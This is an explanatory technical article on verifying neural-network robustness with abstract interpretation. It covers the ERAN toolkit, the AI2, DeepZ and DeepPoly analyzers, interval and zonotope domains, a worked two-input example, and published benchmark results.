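# ERAN and other neural-network verifiers based on abstract interpretation: what they prove and how their results compare

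## What a neural-network verifier is asked, and how abstract interpretation answers

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given property of a trained network holds for every input in some set. The set is usually infinite, so the verifier can't just run the network on each input. A research group at ETH Zurich built one such verifier, ERAN (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks). It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for proving facts about ordinary software.

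### Networks and properties

The networks considered here are feed-forward, meaning that numbers pass through a series of layers without loops. Each node in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds them up and adds a constant (an affine operation), then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A very popular choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants. They are fixed before verification, so the network is a known function $N$ from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. A classifier outputs one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

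What would it mean to prove such a thing correct? In 1949 Alan Turing could prove that a small program computes factorials, because "factorial" has a definition. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody has a comparable definition of recognising a cat, and that the lack of one is the whole reason for using a neural network. So verification settles for something narrower. A property consists of a condition on the inputs (the precondition $\phi$) and a condition on the outputs (the postcondition $\psi$), and the claim is that the first guarantees the second:

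$$\text{for all } x:\quad x \in \phi \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \in \psi.$$

The standard example is local robustness. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, define it as the requirement that all samples in the neighbourhood of a given input get the same label. For images the neighbourhood is usually a box. Given an image $x$ with label $t$, the verifier has to show that

$$\arg\max_i N(x')_i = t \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

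where $\|x - x'\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Every pixel may get brighter or darker by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. With $r$ labels the proof comes down to $r - 1$ comparisons, one between the score for $t$ and the score for each rival label.

Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negligible $\epsilon$ makes the result uninformative, while a large one includes images that really do show something else, so a changed label is reasonable. The property also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so a network can be robust around a thousand test images and still not be robust around another.

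Properties need not be about robustness. Albarghouthi describes one for a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and the two speeds lie in certain ranges, the network's score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500. The system chooses the action with the lowest score, so the property is meant to keep it from overreacting to a distant aircraft. Albarghouthi thinks that finding the right properties is harder than verifying them, and a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down.

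### Why testing can't settle the question

An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Singh, Gehr and colleagues observe in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019) that even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be $2^{784}$ (about $10^{236}$) images to try. Real perturbations allow many more than two values per pixel.

Instead of going through the list, adversarial attacks use the network's gradients to look for an input that breaks the property, and they often find one quickly. But if an attack finds nothing, the property may still be false, as Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) stress in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. Some tools only search for counterexamples. One of them is DNNF, which never reports that a property holds, as Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021)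 describe in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*.

A verifier proper can give one of three verdicts:

- *proved*: the property holds for every input that meets the precondition;
- *violated*: the verifier has found a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition and whose output breaks the postcondition;
- *unknown*: neither of these, perhaps because time ran out.

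ERAN prints these as "Verified safe", "Verified unsafe" and "Failed". "Failed" means that ERAN could not decide either way, not that the network is unsafe.

Anyone can check a verdict of "violated" by running the network on the counterexample, but no single input can confirm a verdict of "proved". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when two tools in the yearly competition contradict each other, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation, because only that tool can produce evidence.

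So trust in a "proved" has to come from the method. A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question it is given.

Completeness is possible for ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive within the set under analysis. Splitting the problem at an unstable neuron gives two cases, one with the input negative and one with it positive, and the neuron's ReLU is linear in each. Splitting at every unstable neuron leaves only linear problems, which a computer can solve exactly. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses this argument to show that *MN-BaB*, a later verifier, is complete. However, $n$ unstable neurons can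 produce $2^n$ cases, and the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Abstract interpretation gives up completeness in exchange for speed.

### Running a network on a whole set

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a general theory of approximating what programs do. It has been used successfully in industry. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) gives the example of Astrée, an analyzer that checks aircraft control software for run-time errors. Astrée handles programs of a few million lines and raises very few false alarms.

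The idea carries over to networks quite directly. Ideally, the analysis would compute $N(X)$, the set of all outputs the network can produce from inputs in $X$. A computer can't store an arbitrary infinite set, so the analysis uses only sets that a few numbers can describe. A family of such sets is called an *abstract domain*. Intervals are the simplest example, and zonotopes (roughly, boxes whose sides can slant) are another. Here $a$ denotes a description in the domain, and $\gamma(a)$ denotes the set of values it describes.

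Next, each operation in the network needs an *abstract transformer*, a rule that takes the description of the operation's inputs and returns a description of its outputs. For an operation $f$ with transformer $f^\#$, soundness means that

$$f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(a)) \quad\text{for every } a.$$

The new shape contains every point that $f$ can produce from the old one. It may also contain other points, because the domain often has no shape that exactly matches the true set of results. Such a shape is called an *over-approximation* of the true set, and its *precision* is how closely it fits that set.

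The nice part is that nobody has to prove anything about a whole network. It is enough to check each kind of operation once. Suppose $f^\#$ and $g^\#$ are sound and the network applies $f$ and then $g$. Then

$$g(f(\gamma(a))) \;\subseteq\; g(\gamma(f^\#(a))) \;\subseteq\; \gamma(g^\#(f^\#(a))).$$

The first step holds because $f^\#$ is sound, and applying $g$ to a larger set can't lose any results. The second step holds because $g^\#$ is sound. Repeating the argument layer by layer, starting from a shape that contains $X$, shows that the final shape $a_{\text{out}}$ contains $N(X)$. If that shape lies inside the postcondition, so does $N(X)$, and the property holds.

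Suppose instead that part of $\gamma(a_{\text{out}})$ lies outside the postcondition. That part may include outputs that the network actually produces, which would make the property false, or it may consist entirely of points added by the approximation. The verifier cannot tell which from the shape alone, so it must answer "unknown". To report "violated", it generally needs a separate search for an actual counterexample.

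### A network small enough to do by hand

Singh and colleagues (2019) explain their method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. The network is small enough to work out the true answer by hand and compare it with what an analysis returns. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, which can be thought of as the pixels of a two-pixel image, both lie in $[-1, 1]$. The property to prove is that the output $x_{11}$ always exceeds the output $x_{12}$, so that every such image gets the same label.

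The interval domain gives each neuron a lower bound and an upper bound, and records nothing else. Its transformers fit on three lines:

$$[l, u] + [l', u'] = [l + l',\; u + u']$$
$$[l, u] - [l', u'] = [l - u',\; u - l']$$
$$\mathrm{ReLU}([l, u]) = [\max(0, l),\; \max(0, u)]$$

All three rules are sound. If $x$ is at least $l$ and $y$ is at least $l'$, then $x + y$ is at least $l + l'$, and the other bounds follow similarly. The ReLU rule works because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. The third column below shows the bounds from applying the rules from top to bottom, and the fourth shows the exact range of each neuron.

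| Neuron | Definition | Interval analysis | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_4$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_5$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_6$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_7$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_8$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_9$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_7)$ | $[0, 4]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
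| $x_{10}$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_8)$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | $[1, 7]$ | $[1, 5]$ |
| $x_{12}$ | $x_{10}$ | $[0, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |

The first loss of precision comes at $x_7$. Each of $x_5$ and $x_6$ can reach 2, so the addition rule allows their sum to reach 4. But $x_5 = 2$ requires $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, which makes $x_6 = 0$. The two neurons depend on the same inputs and can't both be large, but a pair of separate ranges can't represent this. This overestimate carries through $x_9$ to $x_{11}$, which gets an upper bound of 7 although its true maximum is 5.

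The analysis puts $x_{11}$ in $[1, 7]$ and $x_{12}$ in $[0, 2]$. Subtracting the second range from the first gives $[-1, 7]$ for $x_{11} - x_{12}$, which includes negative numbers, so the verdict on the property is "unknown". The box of outputs contains, for instance, the point $x_{11} = 1$, $x_{12} = 2$, which violates the property. The network cannot produce this point, because it gives $x_{12} = 2$ only for the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where $x_{11}$ is 5.

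Tightening the loose upper bound of 7 doesn't help, because even perfect bounds on each output separately would leave the question open. The true ranges, $[1, 5]$ and $[0, 2]$, also overlap, and subtracting them still gives a lower bound of $-1$.

What's missing is the relation between the outputs. Both of them contain $x_{10}$, and in the difference it cancels:

$$x_{11} - x_{12} = (x_9 + x_{10} + 1) - x_{10} = x_9 + 1 \ge 1.$$

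So the property holds, with a margin between 1 and 3. Interval subtraction gives a lower bound of $-1$ because it pairs the smallest $x_{11}$, which needs $x_{10} = 0$, with the largest $x_{12}$, which needs $x_{10} = 2$, even though $x_{10}$ cannot have both values at once. Albarghouthi gives a smaller example of the same effect, a network that computes $-x + x$. Its output is always 0, but for $x$ in $[0, 1]$ intervals give $[-1, 1]$.

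In this case, intervals suffice if the analyzer first simplifies the margin to $x_9 + 1$. Since $x_9$ lies in $[0, 4]$, the margin lies in $[1, 5]$, which proves the property. This works because the shared neuron is right before the outputs. When the sharing happens further back, with ReLUs in between, there may be nothing left to cancel at the end, and the shape itself has to record the relations between neurons. Zonotopes do this, and so does the domain of DeepPoly, ERAN's central method.

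Richer shapes take more time and memory. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) notes that intervals scale better but give looser bounds, and that there is in general no single best sound transformer, because two sound approximations of the same operation may each exclude points that the other includes. This is why ERAN contains several methods and lets the user choose.

### ERAN: origin, scope and present state

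ERAN comes from the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab at ETH Zurich. Its entry in the 2021 competition listed Mark Niklas Müller, Gagandeep Singh (by then at the University of Illinois), Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev. ERAN replaces AI2, the lab's first analyzer of this kind. On its project page, ETH Zurich asks researchers who want to compare against AI2 to use ERAN instead.

A *network analyzer* takes a set of inputs and returns bounds on the network's outputs. ERAN is a verifier that combines several network analyzers with the code that turns their bounds into a verdict. The two basic analyzers are DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, and DeepPoly, which keeps linear bounds that relate each neuron to earlier ones. GPUPoly runs DeepPoly on graphics processors for larger networks. RefineZono and RefinePoly start from the bounds of DeepZ and DeepPoly, respectively, and tighten them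 with linear programming, in which an outside solver is given an optimisation problem with linear constraints.

ERAN accepts fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (in which some connections skip layers). It handles ReLU, the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh, and max-pooling, which takes the largest of a group of values. The project page mostly covers small-image classifiers (for MNIST digits and CIFAR10 colour photographs) and the aircraft networks. The largest network it offers for download, a residual one for CIFAR10, has about 967,000 units. The input set can be a box around an image, a zonotope from a file, or the set of images produced by rotating or slightly warping a picture.

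The user can also choose between an incomplete and a complete mode. In incomplete mode, at least part of the analysis stays approximate, so a true property may come back as "Failed". This mode can still use the solver; RefinePoly, for instance, can pass it an exact encoding of the last few layers. In complete mode, ERAN passes the solver the bounds from the chosen domain and an exact encoding of the whole network, with yes-or-no variables for the ReLU cases. In both modes, if the proof fails, ERAN looks for an adversarial example. For the 2021 competition, the team instead had ERAN's incomplete mode search for an adversarial example first, then try increasingly precise shapes that took more computation. ERAN's arithmetic accounts for floating-point rounding except inside the solver.

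It is unclear whether anyone still maintains ERAN. In 2021 it was among the leaders, and Brix and colleagues put either it or a rival called OVAL in third place, depending on how one measures start-up time and settles disagreements. The following year MN-BaB, which builds on DeepPoly's approximations, came second. ERAN is not among the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. As of April 2024, its project page mentioned no paper later than January 2022, but did not say that work had stopped. It looks like a finished research tool that people keep for comparison. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, including Gagandeep Singh, still uses it as a baseline. The paper's new system, Scepter, speeds up analyses that the Zurich group published in 2018 and 2019. On ordinary processors, it runs DeepPoly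 87.4 times faster than ERAN does, and DeepZ 522 times faster.

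## AI2 and DeepZ: the first analyzers, built on zonotopes

*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) credits Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella with using intervals to analyze neural networks in 2010. According to Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich, that work succeeded only on a network with six neurons. Their own analyzer, AI2, published in 2018, was the first of this kind to handle realistic networks, including a convolutional one with about 53,000 neurons. DeepZ followed later that year, keeping AI2's zonotopes but replacing its rule for ReLU.

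### Layers as affine operations with cases

AI2 rewrites every layer as a "conditional affine transformation". Such a transformation is an affine map $Wx + b$, a list of cases with a transformation for each case, or a chain of transformations. The conditions can only compare two coordinates with each other or one coordinate with zero.

Most common layers fit. ReLU on a layer of $n$ neurons becomes $n$ steps, one for each coordinate:

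$$\mathrm{ReLU}_i(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x_i \ge 0 \\ x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } 0 & \text{if } x_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across an image. Before its ReLU, the layer is also an affine map. Its matrix is large and mostly zeros, with the same few weights repeated throughout. Max-pooling over four values needs four cases, one for each value that could be the largest.

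After this rewriting, an abstract domain needs only three main operations: applying an affine map to a shape, intersecting a shape with a condition (a *meet*), and covering two shapes with a single one (a *join*). If all three are sound, so is the analysis of the whole network. AI2 could therefore use the domains in Apron, an existing library for analysing ordinary programs, which offers boxes, zonotopes and general polyhedra. Polyhedra fit most closely, but analysis with them took several days on the smallest networks that Gehr and colleagues tried, which left boxes and zonotopes.

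### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i e_i, \qquad e_i \in [-1, 1].$$

Nothing here is random. Each $e_i$ is just an unknown number between $-1$ and $1$. The neuron's range is easy to read off, since the sum is largest when every noise term pushes in the same direction:

$$\Big[\,c - \sum_i |a_i|,\;\; c + \sum_i |a_i|\,\Big].$$

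Zonotopes are more useful than intervals because different neurons can share noise terms. If $e_1$ appears in the expressions for two neurons, its value affects both, so the zonotope captures how their values vary together.

Affine layers lose nothing. Stack the expressions for a layer's neurons, so that the zonotope is the set of all points $c + Ae$, where $e$ is the list of noise terms and $A$ holds the weights. Applying the layer to such a point gives

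$$W(c + Ae) + b = (Wc + b) + (WA)\,e.$$

The result is again a centre plus weighted noise terms. Each choice of $e$ gives one point of the old zonotope and that point's image in the new one, so the new zonotope is exactly the set of images. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this rule unchanged.

The small network from the previous section shows the difference from intervals. Its inputs are $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$, so the first layer gives

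$$x_3 = e_1 + e_2, \qquad x_4 = e_1 - e_2.$$

The neurons $x_3$ and $x_4$ both range over $[-2, 2]$, so intervals allow the pair to be anywhere in the square $[-2, 2]^2$. The zonotope is the diamond $|x_3| + |x_4| \le 2$, which has half the area of the square and contains exactly the pairs that the network can produce.

### Why splitting at every ReLU is expensive

At an unstable ReLU, AI2 cuts the shape into a part where the neuron's input is non-negative and a part where it is negative, then sets the neuron to zero in the negative part. If AI2 kept both parts separate, the number of shapes could double at every unstable neuron, as the number of cases does in complete verification. So it joins them into one shape before moving on to the next neuron.

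Both the cut and the join are approximate for zonotopes. A zonotope is symmetric around its centre, and half of one usually isn't a zonotope, so AI2 has to cover the half with something larger. In a two-neuron example from Gehr and colleagues, the shape that AI2 keeps for the non-negative case still reaches down to $-1$. After the join, the analysis can't prove that the first neuron's output is at least zero, even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

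AI2 can compromise between joining all zonotopes and joining none by keeping a set of up to $N$. When it has more than $N$, it joins pairs whose bounding boxes have nearby centres. The running time then grows polynomially with $N$ instead of doubling at each neuron. But every cut and join still works on whole shapes, and AI2 has to process the neurons in a layer one after another.

### What AI2 proved

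Gehr and colleagues trained classifiers for MNIST digits and CIFAR10 photographs, with one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones for each dataset. The largest fully connected network had nine layers of 200 neurons. For a bound $\delta$, the perturbation lets each pixel with a value of at least $1 - \delta$ brighten independently to any value up to 1 and leaves darker pixels unchanged. Ten images and six values of $\delta$, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties per network.

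This is a fairly mild perturbation, because most pixels in an image of a white digit on a black background can't change. For one image of an 8, only 84 of the 784 pixels can change even at the largest $\delta$.

AI2 proved considerably more properties with zonotopes than with intervals. On the nine-layer MNIST network, it proved 11 of the 60 properties with intervals and 43 with zonotopes. On the CIFAR10 network of the same shape, it proved 25 with intervals and 35 with zonotopes. On the convolutional MNIST network, it proved nothing with intervals once $\delta$ reached 0.025, but proved 80% of the properties with zonotopes at both 0.025 and 0.045. AI2 took at most a minute and a half per property on that network and up to an hour on the convolutional CIFAR10 network, where zonotopes had a smaller advantage.

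The benefit of using sets of zonotopes is less clear. Gehr and colleagues report 45 proofs with up to 64 zonotopes on the nine-layer MNIST network, only two more than with a single zonotope. They also write that the larger sets proved more properties at each of four values of $\delta$, which would require at least four more proofs, so the two statements can't both be right.

They then compared AI2 with Reluplex, a complete verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues had published in 2017 and that relies on a constraint solver. With a limit of one hour per property, the results on the fully connected MNIST networks were:

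- On networks with up to 600 neurons, the two tools proved roughly the same properties.
- On the network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 of 60 and Reluplex proved 3.
- On the nine-layer network, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex none, although Reluplex did find counterexamples to some properties.

Since Reluplex is complete, the match on the small networks suggests that AI2's approximations rarely prevented a proof there, although the comparison is imperfect because Reluplex crashed on some of the properties. The difference on the large networks comes from speed. Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for properties that AI2 had proved within minutes.

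Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare defences, which are ways of training a network to resist attacks. They used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves an image along a single direction computed from the network's gradient. For each of 20 images, they searched for the longest step $\delta$ for which AI2 could prove the whole line segment safe. The average was 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences that add a penalty based on this attack to the training objective, and 0.209 for a defence that trains on a stronger, multi-step version of the attack. These averages are lower bounds on the true safe lengths, and a defence can raise these bounds by making the network more robust or easier to analyse.

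### DeepZ's rule for an unstable ReLU

In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues call AI2's treatment of ReLU slow and imprecise, which they attribute to the join. Their analyzer, DeepZ, never cuts a shape. If a neuron's input can't be negative, DeepZ copies the input's expression, and if it can't be positive, DeepZ sets the output to zero, both of which are exact.

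The remaining case is a neuron $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ whose input ranges over $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$. A zonotope can't represent the bend in the ReLU's graph exactly, so DeepZ encloses the graph in a parallelogram with two vertical sides, at $l$ and $u$, and two sides of slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The next step is to find the slope that minimizes the parallelogram's area.

Consider the difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \lambda x$. It equals $-\lambda x$ to the left of zero and $(1 - \lambda)x$ to the right, so its smallest value is 0, at $x = 0$. Its largest value is at one of the two ends, either $-\lambda l$ or $(1 - \lambda)u$. The parallelogram has to be tall enough for both, so its area is

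$$\max\big(-\lambda l,\; (1 - \lambda)u\big)\cdot(u - l).$$

As $\lambda$ increases, $-\lambda l$ grows and $(1 - \lambda)u$ shrinks. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \text{with height } \frac{-ul}{u - l}.$$

The output now lies somewhere between $\lambda x$ and $\lambda x$ plus this height. To write that as a zonotope, DeepZ takes the line halfway up and adds a new noise term that covers half the height in each direction:

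$$\hat{y} = \lambda\hat{x} + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u - l)}.$$

Since $l$ is negative, $\mu$ is positive. The upper side of the parallelogram joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower side passes through the origin and drops below zero to $\lambda l$ at the left end. So DeepZ allows $y$ to be anywhere in $[\lambda l, u]$, although the true range is $[0, u]$.

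Minimising this area is a heuristic. Singh, Laurel and colleagues explain why no zonotope rule for an unstable ReLU can be best in every case: the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope, so there is no general way to combine two sound rules into one that is at least as tight as both. The area also involves only one neuron's input and output. Singh and colleagues rejected minimising the volume of the whole zonotope because it would take too much computation.

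In return, the rule takes very little computation. It changes only one neuron's expression, so a computer can process a whole layer in parallel, and the work for each neuron is proportional to the number of noise terms. That number goes up by one for every unstable neuron. A larger perturbation makes more neurons unstable and so slows the analysis.

DeepZ treats the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh in a similar way. The lower side of the parallelogram passes through the left end of the curve, and the upper side through the right end. Both sides have the smaller of the curve's slopes at its two ends, because a steeper parallelogram could cut off part of the curve. DeepZ can't represent these functions exactly, as it can a stable ReLU, so every neuron whose input can vary gets a new noise term.

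### The small network again

In the small network, $x_3$ and $x_4$ both range over $[-2, 2]$, so their ReLUs are unstable. The rule gives each a slope of $2/4 = 0.5$ and $\mu = 4/8 = 0.5$. At the next pair of ReLUs, $x_8$ also ranges over $[-2, 2]$ and gets the same values, while $x_7$ ranges over $[-1, 3]$ and gets a slope of $0.75$ and $\mu = 0.375$.

| Neuron | DeepZ expression | DeepZ range | Interval range |
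|---|---|---|---|
| $x_5$ | $0.5 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2 + 0.5e_3$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_6$ | $0.5 + 0.5e_1 - 0.5e_2 + 0.5e_4$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
| $x_7$ | $1 + e_1 + 0.5e_3 + 0.5e_4$ | $[-1, 3]$ | $[0, 4]$ |
| $x_8$ | $e_2 + 0.5e_3 - 0.5e_4$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $x_9$ | $1.125 + 0.75e_1 + 0.375e_3 + 0.375e_4 + 0.375e_5$ | $[-0.75, 3]$ | $[0, 4]$ |
| $x_{10}$, $x_{12}$ | $0.5 + 0.5e_2 + 0.25e_3 - 0.25e_4 + 0.5e_6$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $[0, 2]$ |
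| $x_{11}$ | $2.625 + 0.75e_1 + 0.5e_2 + 0.625e_3 + 0.125e_4 + 0.375e_5 + 0.5e_6$ | $[-0.25, 5.5]$ | $[1, 7]$ |
| $x_{11} - x_{12}$ | $2.125 + 0.75e_1 + 0.375e_3 + 0.375e_4 + 0.375e_5$ | $[0.25, 4]$ | $[-1, 7]$ |

The last row proves the property, because a margin of at least 0.25 means that $x_{11}$ always exceeds $x_{12}$. Plain intervals could not show this. All the noise terms from $x_{10}$ cancel in the subtraction, without anyone having to simplify the formula first. A smaller cancellation happens at $x_7$. The input $x_2$ raises $x_5$ and lowers $x_6$, so $e_2$ drops out of their sum and the upper bound falls from 4 to 3. This also lowers the upper bound on $x_{11}$ from 7 to 5.5, although the true maximum is 5.

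But DeepZ's lower bound for $x_7$ is $-1$, even though $x_7$ is the sum of two ReLU outputs and so can't be negative. At the input $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 0$, both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are $-1$, so both ReLUs return 0 and $x_7$ is 0. In DeepZ's expressions, the same input gives $x_5 = 0.5e_3$ and $x_6 = 0.5e_4$. Each can be as low as $-0.5$, because the lower side of each parallelogram is below zero there, so their sum can be as low as $-1$.

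The real $x_7$ is never negative, so the ReLU that turns it into $x_9$ leaves it unchanged. But the range DeepZ computes for $x_7$ includes negative numbers, so DeepZ applies the rule for unstable neurons and adds another noise term, $e_5$. Surprisingly, this improves the bound on the margin. The slope of 0.75 raises the lowest value from $-1$ to $-0.75$, and the margin's lower bound comes out at 0.25. If DeepZ had copied the expression for $x_7$ unchanged, the bound would have been 0, which is not enough to prove that $x_{11}$ is strictly larger.

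Zonotopes can therefore give looser bounds than intervals. Several of their lower bounds in the table are worse than the interval ones, and simplifying the margin by hand before using intervals gave a lower bound of 1. Singh, Laurel and colleagues make the same point more generally. In theory, DeepZ's rule for ReLU is no more precise than the interval rule, but it gives better verification results in practice because it keeps the dependence between a neuron's input and output.

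### DeepZ's experiments in 2018

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. They used the standard box around each image, so their percentages can't be compared with AI2's results for brightening.

One experiment compared AI2, DeepZ and Fast-Lin, a tool that computes linear bounds on a network's outputs, on a small MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, for $\epsilon$ between 0.005 and 0.03. AI2 was slower than DeepZ and proved clearly fewer properties. DeepZ proved the same share of properties as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster.

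The results that attracted attention were for much larger networks:

| Dataset | Network | Hidden neurons | $\epsilon$ | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST | Skip (residual) | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
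| CIFAR10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The MNIST ConvBig network has 48,064 hidden neurons, not the 34,688 that Singh and colleagues list. The layers they describe in their appendix add up to the larger figure, which ETH Zurich's SRI Lab also gives on ERAN's project page.

All the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, a method from the same lab. DiffAI runs an abstract interpretation of the network during training and adjusts the weights so that the proofs are more likely to succeed. The 97% is therefore little evidence of how DeepZ would do on an ordinary network of that size.

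DeepZ also proved properties of some networks whose training was less favourable to verification. On a fully connected MNIST network with about 3,000 hidden neurons, trained on adversarial examples, it proved 95% of the properties at $\epsilon = 0.04$, in 22 seconds or less on average. With sigmoid or tanh in place of ReLU, it proved 74% at $\epsilon = 0.03$. On a mid-sized convolutional network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, it proved 82% with sigmoid but only 33% with tanh. On fully connected CIFAR10 networks with ReLU, training on adversarial examples hardly increased the share that DeepZ could prove.

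Singh and colleagues also designed DeepZ to account for rounding in computer arithmetic, a claim that needs separate treatment.

These figures are out of date. They come from ordinary server and desktop processors of the time, and Scepter has since made the same analysis hundreds of times faster. A 2025 survey by Singh, Laurel and colleagues describes abstract domains that scale to networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers. Zonotopes are still in use. PyRAT, a verifier described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), offers them both in their plain form and with added inequality constraints. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also builds on them and, like DeepZ, adds one noise term for each unstable ReLU.

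## DeepPoly: the method at the centre of ERAN

DeepZ encloses the graph of an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in January 2019, lets the two lines have different slopes. It is now one of the most widely used analyses of its kind.

### What DeepPoly stores

DeepPoly numbers the neurons in the order in which the network computes them. It counts the affine step and the ReLU of a hidden neuron separately, as the numbering $x_1$ to $x_{12}$ in the small network already does. For each neuron $x_i$ it stores a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier neurons, plus two numbers:

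$$a_i^{\le}(x) \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; a_i^{\ge}(x), \qquad l_i \le x_i \le u_i,$$

where $a_i^{\le}$ and $a_i^{\ge}$ each have the form $v + \sum_{j<i} w_j x_j$. The set $\gamma(a)$ that this describes consists of all points that satisfy every linear bound. The numbers $l_i$ and $u_i$ don't remove any points from it. DeepPoly works them out from the linear bounds and keeps them because the ReLU transformer needs to know whether its input can change sign.

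A polyhedron is a set defined by linear inequalities. General polyhedra can have any number of inequalities, which is why AI2's analysis with polyhedra took days on tiny networks. DeepPoly instead allows exactly two inequalities per neuron.

Without this limit, the number of bounds could grow exponentially. The tightest shape with straight sides around the graph of an unstable ReLU $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is a triangle with two lower sides, $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$. If the analysis kept both, a later neuron that adds up $p$ such outputs could use either lower bound for each of them, which gives $2^p$ lower bounds for the sum. In the small network, $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$ would already have four: $0$, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_3 + x_4$. DeepPoly keeps only one lower side, so the number never grows.

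### The transformers

For an affine neuron, both linear bounds are the neuron's own formula, so they are exact. Finding $l_i$ and $u_i$ takes more work and requires the back-substitution described below.

DeepPoly handles stable ReLUs exactly, as DeepZ does: both linear bounds equal the input, or both are zero. In the unstable case, with $l < 0 < u$, the upper bound is the line through the two ends of the graph:

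$$y \le \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

This is also the upper side of DeepZ's parallelogram. For the lower bound, any line $y \ge \lambda x$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is valid. DeepPoly picks the slope that leaves the smallest area between the two lines:

$$\int_l^u \left(\frac{u(x-l)}{u-l} - \lambda x\right) dx \;=\; \frac{u-l}{2}\,\big(u - \lambda(u + l)\big).$$

The area is linear in $\lambda$, so it is smallest at $\lambda = 0$ or $\lambda = 1$. If $u > -l$, the slope is 1 and the area is $\tfrac12(-l)(u-l)$. Most of the input range is then positive, where the ReLU equals its input, so the line $y = x$ stays close to the graph. If $u < -l$, the slope is 0 and the area is $\tfrac12 u(u-l)$. If $u = -l$, both slopes give the same area and DeepPoly uses 0. DeepZ's slope, $u/(u-l)$, is between 0 and 1 and gives an area of $-ul$, which is never smaller than DeepPoly's.

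The new numeric bounds are $\lambda l$ and $u$. When the slope $\lambda$ is 1, DeepPoly therefore stores a negative lower bound for a ReLU's output. The reason comes up in the soundness proof.

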